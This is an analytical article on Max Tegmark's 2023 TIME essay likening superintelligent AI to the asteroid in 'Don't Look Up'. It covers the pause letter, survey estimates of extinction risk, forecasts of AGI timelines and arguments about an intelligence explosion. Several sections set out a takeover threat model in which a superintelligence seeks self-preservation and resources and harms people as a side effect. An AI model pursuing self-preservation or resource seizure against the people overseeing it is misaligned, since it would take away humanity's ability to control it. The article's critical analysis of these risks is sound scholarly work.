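# Max Tegmark's 2023 TIME essay on "Don't Look Up" thinking about AI

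## What the essay says and how it was first received

On 25 April 2023, TIME magazine published *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an opinion essay by Max Tegmark, a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The essay compares a future AI far more intelligent than people to an asteroid on course for Earth. Tegmark writes that people are responding to the prospect of such an AI with denial, mockery and resignation, much like the characters in the film *Don't Look Up*.

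Tegmark, who came to AI research from cosmology, is co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disasters such as nuclear war. His essay appeared a month after the institute's open letter asking AI companies to pause, and in part it makes the same request again.

### The pause letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its strongest language model at the time, about a week before the letter's date of 22 March. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and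 outside experts would write common safety rules strict enough to make any complying system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent auditors would enforce them. The institute also made a longer list of requests concerning governments, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and legal liability for harm.

The letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear. The Future of Life Institute's staff, who had written the letter after consulting researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, addressed this nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They wrote that most researchers accept the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Other AI research could continue, and nobody would have to withdraw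 a product.

The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but no laboratory paused. Among the signatories, TIME singled out Elon Musk (an adviser to the institute), Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the writer Yuval Noah Harari. A few of the early names were false because someone had shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters had added people who never signed.

### Thirteen things people say about the asteroid

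Tegmark begins by supposing that astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He says one would expect a crash programme to deflect it. He then repeats the passage almost word for word with AI in place of the asteroid, citing a 2022 survey of AI researchers for the same odds, and remarks that no such programme exists.

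In Adam McKay's satire "Don't Look Up", which Netflix released in late 2021, scientists discover an object that will destroy life on Earth (a comet in the film, an asteroid in Tegmark's retelling). They have a workable plan to deflect it, but the plan loses out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists, political convenience and people who deny that the object is there. Some characters want to leave it on course because it is valuable. McKay was mocking the response to climate change, but Tegmark thinks the film fits AI even better.

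Tegmark's argument relies on three terms. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can learn and do most of the intellectual tasks that people can, and his definition explicitly includes developing AI. *Superintelligence* is "general intelligence far beyond human level". An AI is *aligned* if its goals fit with human flourishing and *unaligned* otherwise. The asteroid stands for unaligned superintelligence, so chatbots and even AGI matter in the essay mainly as steps toward it.

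The rest of the essay consists of thirteen common responses to AI, each recast as a remark about the asteroid, with Tegmark's answer underneath. He gives them in a loose order. Sorted by what they deny, they look like this:

| What the response denies | The response, in Tegmark's wording | What he answers with |
|---|---|---|
| That superintelligence is possible | "There is no asteroid" | Intelligence is information processing, in brains or in silicon |
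| That it is near | "It won't hit us for a long time"; "The asteroid will stop before hitting us"; "The asteroid will almost stop" | Shortening forecasts, and AI that improves AI |
| That it is dangerous, or that the outcome would be bad | "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us"; "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable"; "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid"; "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life" | The survey figure, and the record of what humans did to other species |
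| That anything more can or should be done | "We've already taken all necessary precautions"; "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first"; "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" | The six-month pause |
| Nothing about the asteroid, only that people should discuss it | "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems"; "Don't talk about the asteroid" | A comparison with climate change, and a call for open debate |

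Tegmark argues briefly that superintelligence is possible. He calls the belief that only brains can be intelligent "carbon chauvinism" and invites anyone who holds it to name publicly the tasks that AI will never do. This is a good reply to someone who thinks there is a barrier in principle, but he needs his claims about timing to answer the more modest doubt about whether the methods of 2023 would be enough.

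Tegmark argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous because of its competence, not malice. Humans drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos, because they were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horn. A superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal, he argues, would try to preserve itself and gather resources because both would help it reach the goal, and people could die as a side effect they had no way of predicting. He answers readers who are reassured by the idea that AI cannot be conscious or have goals with the example of a heat-seeking missile, which is deadly even though it has no inner life.

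The rhino example shows that indifference is enough to cause harm when the gap in power is wide. It doesn't show that the builders of a superintelligence will fail to give it goals that suit people, since rhinos had no hand in designing humans. To support that claim, Tegmark reports that alignment researchers, himself included, have so far "failed to develop a trustworthy plan", and that AI is gaining power faster than they are learning to direct it. His argument depends more on this report than on the animals, and it leads him to propose the pause, which would give researchers more time.

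### First readers

The news site Futurism covered the essay with a mix of sympathy and impatience. In *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, Maggie Harrison Dupré pointed out that many experts doubted AGI would come soon or at all, and she found Tegmark's answer to them less than convincing. He had cited a Microsoft paper that claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, but she noted that it had not been peer-reviewed and thought it read rather like marketing. She found Bengio's warnings stronger because they were based on how little anyone understands existing systems. She also observed that many experts wanted to slow down whether or not AGI was close, a position that doesn't depend on Tegmark's asteroid analogy.

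On web forums for people worried about AI risk, readers liked the essay mostly for its tone. Four weeks earlier, TIME had run an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent about twenty years trying to get the AI industry to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. A six-month pause and a comparison to a Netflix comedy were easier to share with others. One forum member called Tegmark's essay a favourite piece to send to newcomers, and expected that sceptics would have trouble finding an equally catchy comparison for their own side.

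The same readers had doubts. One objected that Tegmark had presented the views of the minority who answered the survey as those of AI researchers in general. Another wished the essay had made a concrete demand, such as a ban on training anything larger than GPT-4, although Tegmark does mention the pause. A third wondered how much his reputation as a physicist would help persuade people, given some of his more exotic beliefs.

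When TIME profiled Tegmark that September and asked which work of science fiction best represented the likely future of AI, he again named *Don't Look Up*, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence".

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Of the thirteen responses, the one about distraction had the most organised critics behind it in the spring of 2023. The first footnote of the institute's letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of ever larger language models. On 31 March the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply, which Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes at length. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and had proposed some themselves. But they thought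 "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these out, and that it was dangerous to let "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" distract from the conduct of companies that exploit people and concentrate power now.

Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people don't have. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the institute had also cited, told the same reporter that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence, as she had argued in her research. On her view, the line between present harms and existential ones is in the wrong place. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

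Tegmark lists a dozen or so present and near-term harms from AI, including discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses and threats to democracy, and supports more work on all of them. He then argues that refusing to discuss superintelligence because of these harms is like refusing to discuss a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change. His reason is that the other problems will stop mattering if everyone dies in the coming decades.

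Tegmark's asteroid comparison is a fair answer to anyone who accepts that the danger may be real but wants it lower on the agenda. The critics who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" don't accept that. They consider the apocalypse a fantasy that inflates the powers of commercial software, so for them the comparison assumes the point in dispute. Tegmark also doesn't address whether attention to one danger takes attention from the other, a practical question that should matter to both camps.

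In August 2023, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the same argument about regulation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accused corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests, wage theft and biased decisions in housing and health care. Bender was still making this argument to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

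The version about the general public can be tested by experiment, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had another 4,800 Americans. Each group except the control group read five news headlines with opening lines, all about AI as a threat to human existence, all about its immediate harms, or all about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these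 were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction did work on people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both studies that used that scale. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of immediate harms should have gone down, and on the whole they didn't:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
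|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, clearly significant | +0.12, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The drop in perceived impact is the only result that supports the critics. It deserves some weight, but it comes from the second study, in which each participant rated only one statement per category. It did not appear in the larger third study, in which everyone rated all the statements. Participants in the third study also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

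So five alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. Years of such coverage might have a different effect. Participants can also rate every risk as high, while a legislature with a few weeks for an AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget can't give every risk high priority. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

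There is only argument and scattered evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts lawmakers and funders from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the objection that it does and finds a causal gap at each step. For instance, talk of extinction may not have caused the rush of investment in AI, because the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well draw attention from present harms. In its answers about the letter, the institute pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons, both of which deal with harms short of extinction. In Britain, the House of Lords accepted the critics' advice. As *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent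 cultural imposition* reports, it called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them crowd out nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though its committee would not rule out catastrophe. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still lists the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

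## The asteroid comparison and the claim that half of researchers see a 10% risk

Astronomers can estimate the odds that an asteroid will hit the Earth because they can compute its orbit. They measure its position over many nights, work out which paths fit the measurements, and calculate what share of those paths hit the Earth. In February 2025, the odds that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. Roughly a week later, after new measurements, the odds were close to zero.

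Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's chance of impact from its orbit, but there is no equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Tegmark's essay instead offers an argument about how a very competent machine could cause human extinction and a survey figure for how likely AI researchers think this is. Readers have to check the two separately, because the argument includes no probability and the survey figure comes without the researchers' reasons.

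### From competence to extinction

The argument that Tegmark illustrates with the black rhino runs in five steps:

1. A superintelligence will pursue goals and will be far better than people at achieving them.
2. For almost any open-ended goal, staying in operation and gathering resources will help.
3. Unless the system is aligned, harm to people will not count against a plan.
4. People need land, air and energy that such a system could use or alter, and they would be too weak to stop it.
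5. So people could die out as a side effect.

Tegmark's example of a side effect is a machine that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere so that metal won't corrode. He doesn't think this outcome is likely, but it illustrates how such side effects arise. Stuart Russell describes the same mechanism in mathematical terms. Suppose a system chooses the values of *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them. It has no reason to keep the others at any particular value, so it will push one of them to an extreme if that helps even slightly. The objective of Tegmark's machine includes corrosion but not people's need for oxygen. Less oxygen means less corrosion, so the machine does best by removing all the oxygen. An engineer could add a term for oxygen, but would then have to do the same for everything else people care about, and nobody has a full list.

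Most AI researchers accept that this is a real problem. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which Tegmark cites, machine-learning researchers read a summary of Russell's argument and rated it. Of those who answered, 82% called the problem at least moderately important and only 4% thought it wasn't real. They were less sure that it was urgent, with 40% saying it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI and 27% saying it was more valuable.

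The argument has weaker points. Step 2 applies only to open-ended goals, and a system that has to translate one page and then stop gains little by seizing a power station. Step 3 assumes that a system either shares people's goals or gives people no weight. But a system could give people a little weight, and most humans care only a little about rhinos yet humans keep some of them alive in reserves. Step 4 requires the gap in power to open before people have had a chance to correct weaker systems, so it depends heavily on the essay's claims about speed.

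Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher whose 2016 joke about overpopulation on Mars appears in the essay, rejected this line of thought. In "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!", a 2023 newsletter piece, he complained that the arguments he had heard were too vague to assess and amounted to saying that AI could wipe people out. He wrote that he couldn't prove it wouldn't, just as he couldn't prove that Earth's radio signals wouldn't bring hostile aliens.

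Tegmark offers a partial reply in the essay when he says that the rhinos couldn't have predicted what would happen to them either. This is fair up to a point. A club chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing a single move in advance, but that confidence comes from thousands of past games between strong and weak players, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence. If Ng means that nobody has described a mechanism, he is wrong, since steps 2 and 3 describe one, but he is right that the steps don't establish a probability.

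### What the asteroid comparison can and can't do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, address the missing probability in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They point out that estimates of asteroid risk rest on physics and the frequency of past impacts. Forecasters of AI risk have no record of earlier superintelligences and no theory for predicting what one would do, so they must rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for policy.

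Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and has run its surveys since 2016, partly agrees. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, she writes that people should treat the researchers' forecasts as rough estimates, and that the numbers are often a better reason for urgent further study than for acting on the exact values. But she also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on the size of the harms. Even poor guesses can correct the false belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

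The asteroid comparison tests whether people's responses to AI are consistent with the risk they accept. Someone who already accepts a 10% chance of extinction would look foolish giving most of the thirteen responses Tegmark lists, but the comparison can't show that the chance is 10%.

Some other differences between the two dangers make AI look safer, but not all do. Unlike an asteroid, AI is something people could choose not to build. It could also make people rich, and researchers in the 2022 survey gave an average probability of 50% to advanced AI turning out good or extremely good for humanity. Engineers can learn from the failures of weaker AI systems, as long as those failures resemble later ones. But asteroid defence has a method that works at least on a small scale, as NASA showed in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. By Tegmark's own account,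 alignment researchers have no plan they trust, so on this point the comparison makes AI look more manageable than he thinks it is.

In October 2026 Tegmark restated the danger by describing AI as a new species. That comparison suits the argument from competence better, because an asteroid has no goals or abilities. But it loses the main appeal of the asteroid comparison, which is that astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact.

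### Three questions behind one figure

Tegmark cites the survey figure twice. He first says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction, and later says that half of "all" AI researchers do.

AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. It gave each person a random selection of the questions to cover more topics without making the survey longer. Three of the questions could be the source of Tegmark's sentence. One concerns *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

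| What researchers estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| The chance that advances in AI cause extinction, or disempowerment as severe and permanent | Median 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome (162 people answered) | Median 10% |
| The chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming HLMI will exist | Median 5%, mean 14%; 48% gave at least 10%, and 25% gave zero |

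A median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher, so the question about control supports Tegmark's "half" most directly. The 48% on the third question is close enough to half for ordinary speech. The question in the top row is closest to Tegmark's own wording, which doesn't mention control, but it doesn't support his claim. Half of the people who answered it gave at least 5%.

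The second row has a higher probability than the first, even though it describes a special case of the same event. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so anyone who gives it a 10% chance should give at least 10% to extinction caused by AI in general. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the results don't show any individual breaking this rule. AI Impacts suggested that the gap may come from chance differences between the groups or from the *representativeness heuristic*, people's habit of judging a detailed story more likely than a vague one because it is easier to picture.

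Chance became a less convincing explanation in 2023, when AI Impacts asked both questions again with far more respondents and again got medians of 5% for the general event and 10% for the special case. The wording seems to raise the number. The 5% may be too low because the general question doesn't bring to mind the ways things could go wrong, or the 10% may be too high because the narrower question describes a vivid one. The survey results don't show which is the case, and Tegmark used the higher of the two incompatible answers.

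His word "extinction" is also too narrow. Two of the questions include disempowerment, and the third gives extinction only as an example of something extremely bad. Grace says it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that it was a small part, since some respondents wrote about other catastrophes, and she warns that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

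The data do support the claim that, on two of three question wordings, about half of the machine-learning researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. It is still startling that so many members of a profession believe this about their own work, and also that a quarter answered zero. Astronomers who disagreed this much about an asteroid would recheck their measurements.

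### The dispute over 162 answers

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check of the claim. Maria Gunther, in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, and the writer Mathias Sundin also disputed it in Sweden, where Tegmark grew up. The critics' most memorable number was the 162 people who had answered the question about control, about 4% of the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted.

That calculation is a mistake. Most of the 738 respondents didn't answer the question because AI Impacts never showed it to them. It picked the smaller group at random, so that group should resemble the 738 as a random poll resembles the electorate. For a share near one half and a sample of 162 people, the standard error is 0.5/√162, or about 4 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 8 points. If half of the 162 gave at least 10%, the share among everyone willing to reply was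 probably between 42% and 58%, which is imprecise but good enough for a magazine essay.

The people who never replied are a more serious problem. If all of them would have put the risk of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the true share of researchers who put it at 10% or more would be about 8% instead of 48%. If all of them would have put it at 10% or more, the share would be 91%. Both extremes are implausible, but a milder imbalance would matter too. Suppose researchers who see a risk of at least 10% are three times as likely to reply as their colleagues. If their true share is *p*, their share among the replies will be 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*). An observed 40% would then mean a true share of about 18%, and the observed 48% would mean about 24%.

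How likely is such an imbalance? To produce it in the 2022 survey, about 35% of the worried researchers and only 12% of the others would have had to reply. Grace gives several reasons to doubt a gap of that size, most of them from the 2023 survey, which used nearly the same method:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end.
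- Only about 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample.
- Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median risk was still 5%.
- In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including those of organisations known for worrying about AI, and this made no clear difference to the response rate. (She adds that it wasn't a careful experiment.)

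These are good reasons, and the third is the best, since people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to answer a survey out of fear of it. But it supports the median of 5%, whereas Tegmark's claim depends on how many people gave at least 10%. Grace also reports that respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar though somewhat higher numbers, so having too many of them could raise the share who gave at least 10% without moving the median. If researchers who see at least a 10% risk replied only 1.4 times as often as others, the true share would be 40% instead of 48%.

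Some people may also write 5% when they mean something much smaller. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than under ordinary prompting. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that a person who means one in a million and feels obliged to use a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Her point about whole numbers is persuasive for researchers with mathematical training. Still, an estimate of an asteroid's path doesn't change a millionfold when the question is reworded.

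### Later surveys

Fourteen months after the 2022 survey, AI Impacts repeated it with 2,778 respondents, drawn from authors at six publication venues instead of two. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The top of that range must belong to the question about control, because only that question had a median as high as 10%. Tegmark's "half" was too high for every other wording. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

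Critics continued to allege bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns instead that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These biases needn't cancel out, because someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful may give more weight to both very good and very bad outcomes than someone who expects it to stall.

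Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who answers. In 2023, the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%. More than two years of progress in AI between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening at a talk on extinction aren't a representative sample of any wider group.

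AI Impacts has also published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Cian O'Donovan's team at University College London got a very different picture by asking a different question. It surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and, instead of asking for probabilities, asked what worried them most about AI. Ananya Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes how she sorted the 3,718 answers by hand:

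| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Even with the last four rows combined, at most about a tenth of researchers put anything like Tegmark's danger first. This counts against his essay's impression of a profession staring at an asteroid. It doesn't contradict the 2022 figure, though, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry most about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening. Karanam's title is about whether researchers are concerned, but her survey measured only what concerns them most. Grace says this survey had the 4% response rate that critics wrongly attributed to the 2022 one. Grace has a rival survey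 to defend, but a low rate makes it harder to know whom the answers represent.

Researchers' views on what should happen may matter more to Tegmark's case than their probabilities, since he uses the 10% to argue for action. In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. That is easy to support because it doesn't require anyone to stop working. By November 2026 some were going further. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. "Slowing or stopping" groups people who want a little more caution with people who want a ban, and, as with the Harvard audience, it matters how the organisers found their respondents. A researcher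 could also want slower progress because of misuse or lost jobs, while putting the chance of extinction far below 10%.

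## How soon superintelligence might come

The 2022 survey's questions about extinction specified no timeframe, and a 10% chance spread over several centuries would be a poor reason for an urgent effort. Tegmark gives his own timescale, writing that superintelligence is a shorter-term matter than climate change or, for most people, saving for retirement. He argues first that AGI may be near and then that superintelligence may follow it quickly. Each claim needs its own evidence, because AGI could arrive next year and then improve slowly for decades.

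### Signs that AGI was near

In March 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years. He now thought it might take 20 or less, and even five seemed possible. His change of mind matters because he knew the field so well, but his new estimate is hard to prove wrong, since any date up to 2043 fits it.

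Tegmark next cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine and law. They concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. They also found that it planned badly, because it produced text piece by piece and couldn't go back to fix an early mistake. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and outsiders couldn't repeat the work because they had no access to that early version.

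Finally, Tegmark cites Yoshua Bengio's remark that GPT-4 basically passes the Turing test. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Tegmark says only that people "once" viewed it as a test for AGI.

None of this is a systematic forecast. The survey that Tegmark cites twice for its risk figure includes one, but he leaves it out. AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers about high-level machine intelligence, averaged the curves, and got a 50% chance of it by 2059. Tegmark writes that "until fairly recently" about half of researchers thought AGI was at least decades away. The survey indicates that they still thought so about eight months before his essay.

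ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those eight months, though, and Tegmark was right that opinion was moving. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023, the date had moved from 2059 to 2047 in little more than a year. Over the previous six years, it had moved only from 2061 to 2059. The phrase "sooner than we thought" in the subtitle of the 2024 survey suggests that the date moved earlier again.

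These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation*, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. The even-odds date for occupations was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

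### Good's intelligence explosion

Tegmark relies on I. J. Good for the second claim. Good, a mathematician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

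Tegmark inserts a note into the quotation equating Good's machine with what people now call AGI, but by his own definitions the machine is a superintelligence. It is already far beyond any human, while AGI need only do most intellectual tasks that people can. The quoted argument therefore assumes the superintelligence that Tegmark uses it to predict. This gap can be repaired. If an AGI can do AI research about as well as a person, a company can run thousands of copies of it day and night, and the feedback could begin with AGI.

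Whether feedback becomes an explosion depends on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose that machines do all the research and work twice as fast each time their ability doubles. Suppose also that each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year and *k* is 1.5, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and any number of doublings takes less than four years in total. If *k* is 3, the second takes eighteen months and the tenth takes 38 years. By writing "unquestionably", Good assumed that *k* stays below 2. Nobody knows its value, and it may change along the way. This calculation also leaves out chips and experiments, which don't speed up just because the researchers think faster.

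Tegmark answers one objection to Good, that large language models are unlikely to improve themselves rapidly. He replies that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. Humans multiplied their capacity to process information by inventing printing, universities and computers, without growing bigger brains. He argues that better designs must exist, because Einstein's brain was better at physics than GPT-4 while using only 12 watts and far less training data. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the limits of language models are the limits of AI. But it doesn't show when superintelligence might come, because somebody or something has to find the better design first.

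AI Impacts had asked its respondents about a version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022, 33% called the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 46% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. They gave superintelligence lower odds than Tegmark's language suggests. Assuming that HLMI exists, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. Combined with a date of 2059 for HLMI, these estimates suggest superintelligence around the 2080s.

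### The forecast of less than a year

Tegmark writes that the step from AGI to superintelligence will probably take less than a year, "according to a reputable prediction market". He means Metaculus, a site where users enter probabilities free of charge, unlike a market, where traders lose money when they are wrong. Metaculus pools the forecasts and scores them once the answer is known, which can work well for an election. But the 2020 question Tegmark cites, now worded *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, is scheduled to resolve in 2300, so its forecasters have little reason to fear a bad score.

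Their estimate has since grown longer. In early 2025 the median was 19.1 months, with the middle half of the forecast running from 5 months to about 8 years and nearly 15% of the probability beyond 30 years. By October 2025 the median had reached 22.4 months. On a near-identical Metaculus question about "superintelligent AI", casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the forecast was 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months in 2026.

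These longer figures don't refute Tegmark's, because they count from an earlier point. A "weak" AGI on Metaculus must pass a Turing test, do well at school-leaving mathematics and master an old video game, among other things. Unlike Tegmark's AGI, it doesn't have to be able to do AI research. Forecasters could therefore expect superintelligence to take two years from the weak system and less than one from the stronger system without contradicting themselves. But Tegmark's figure no longer has the support he claimed for it.

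### How far away the physical limit is

Tegmark says that the laws of physics would limit an intelligence explosion. A clump of matter could do about "a quadrillion quintillion" (10³³) times more computing than the best machines of 2023, a figure he takes from the physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000).

Lloyd starts from a result in quantum mechanics: a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter, turned entirely into energy, yields *mc*², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit for a kilogram is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁸. The limit is higher by a factor near 10³³, or about 110 doublings.

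At one doubling every two years, the pace people associate with Moore's law, 110 doublings take 220 years. Tegmark expects self-improving machines to cut the doubling time to "weeks or hours". At one doubling a week, 110 doublings take about two years, and at one an hour, less than five days.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant throughout, although designers would have to abandon chips, then atoms, and finally build something that Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It also assumes that more operations mean more intelligence. It doesn't adjust for the mass of a supercomputer, which weighs hundreds of tonnes, so the gap per kilogram is about 18 doublings wider.

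Lloyd's limit caps how far computing can advance but doesn't determine how fast. The difference between 220 years and five days comes entirely from the doubling time. Lloyd extrapolated the historical pace of one doubling every two years and put the limit about 250 years away, while Tegmark assumes a far faster pace. The limit does counter the idea that physics will halt AI at about the human level.

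### The record by December 2026

Events have settled some of Tegmark's claims about timing and left the most important ones open:

| Claim in the essay | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts' forecasts for AGI are getting shorter | Correct, and the trend continued |
| GPT-4 basically passes the Turing test | Too early for GPT-4, but a successor passed in 2025 |
| People will give AI the task of improving AI | Correct |
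| AGI may be near | Much more plausible than in 2023, but not settled |
| Superintelligence will probably follow AGI within a year | Untested |
| Doubling times will fall to weeks or hours, with no humans involved | Has not happened |

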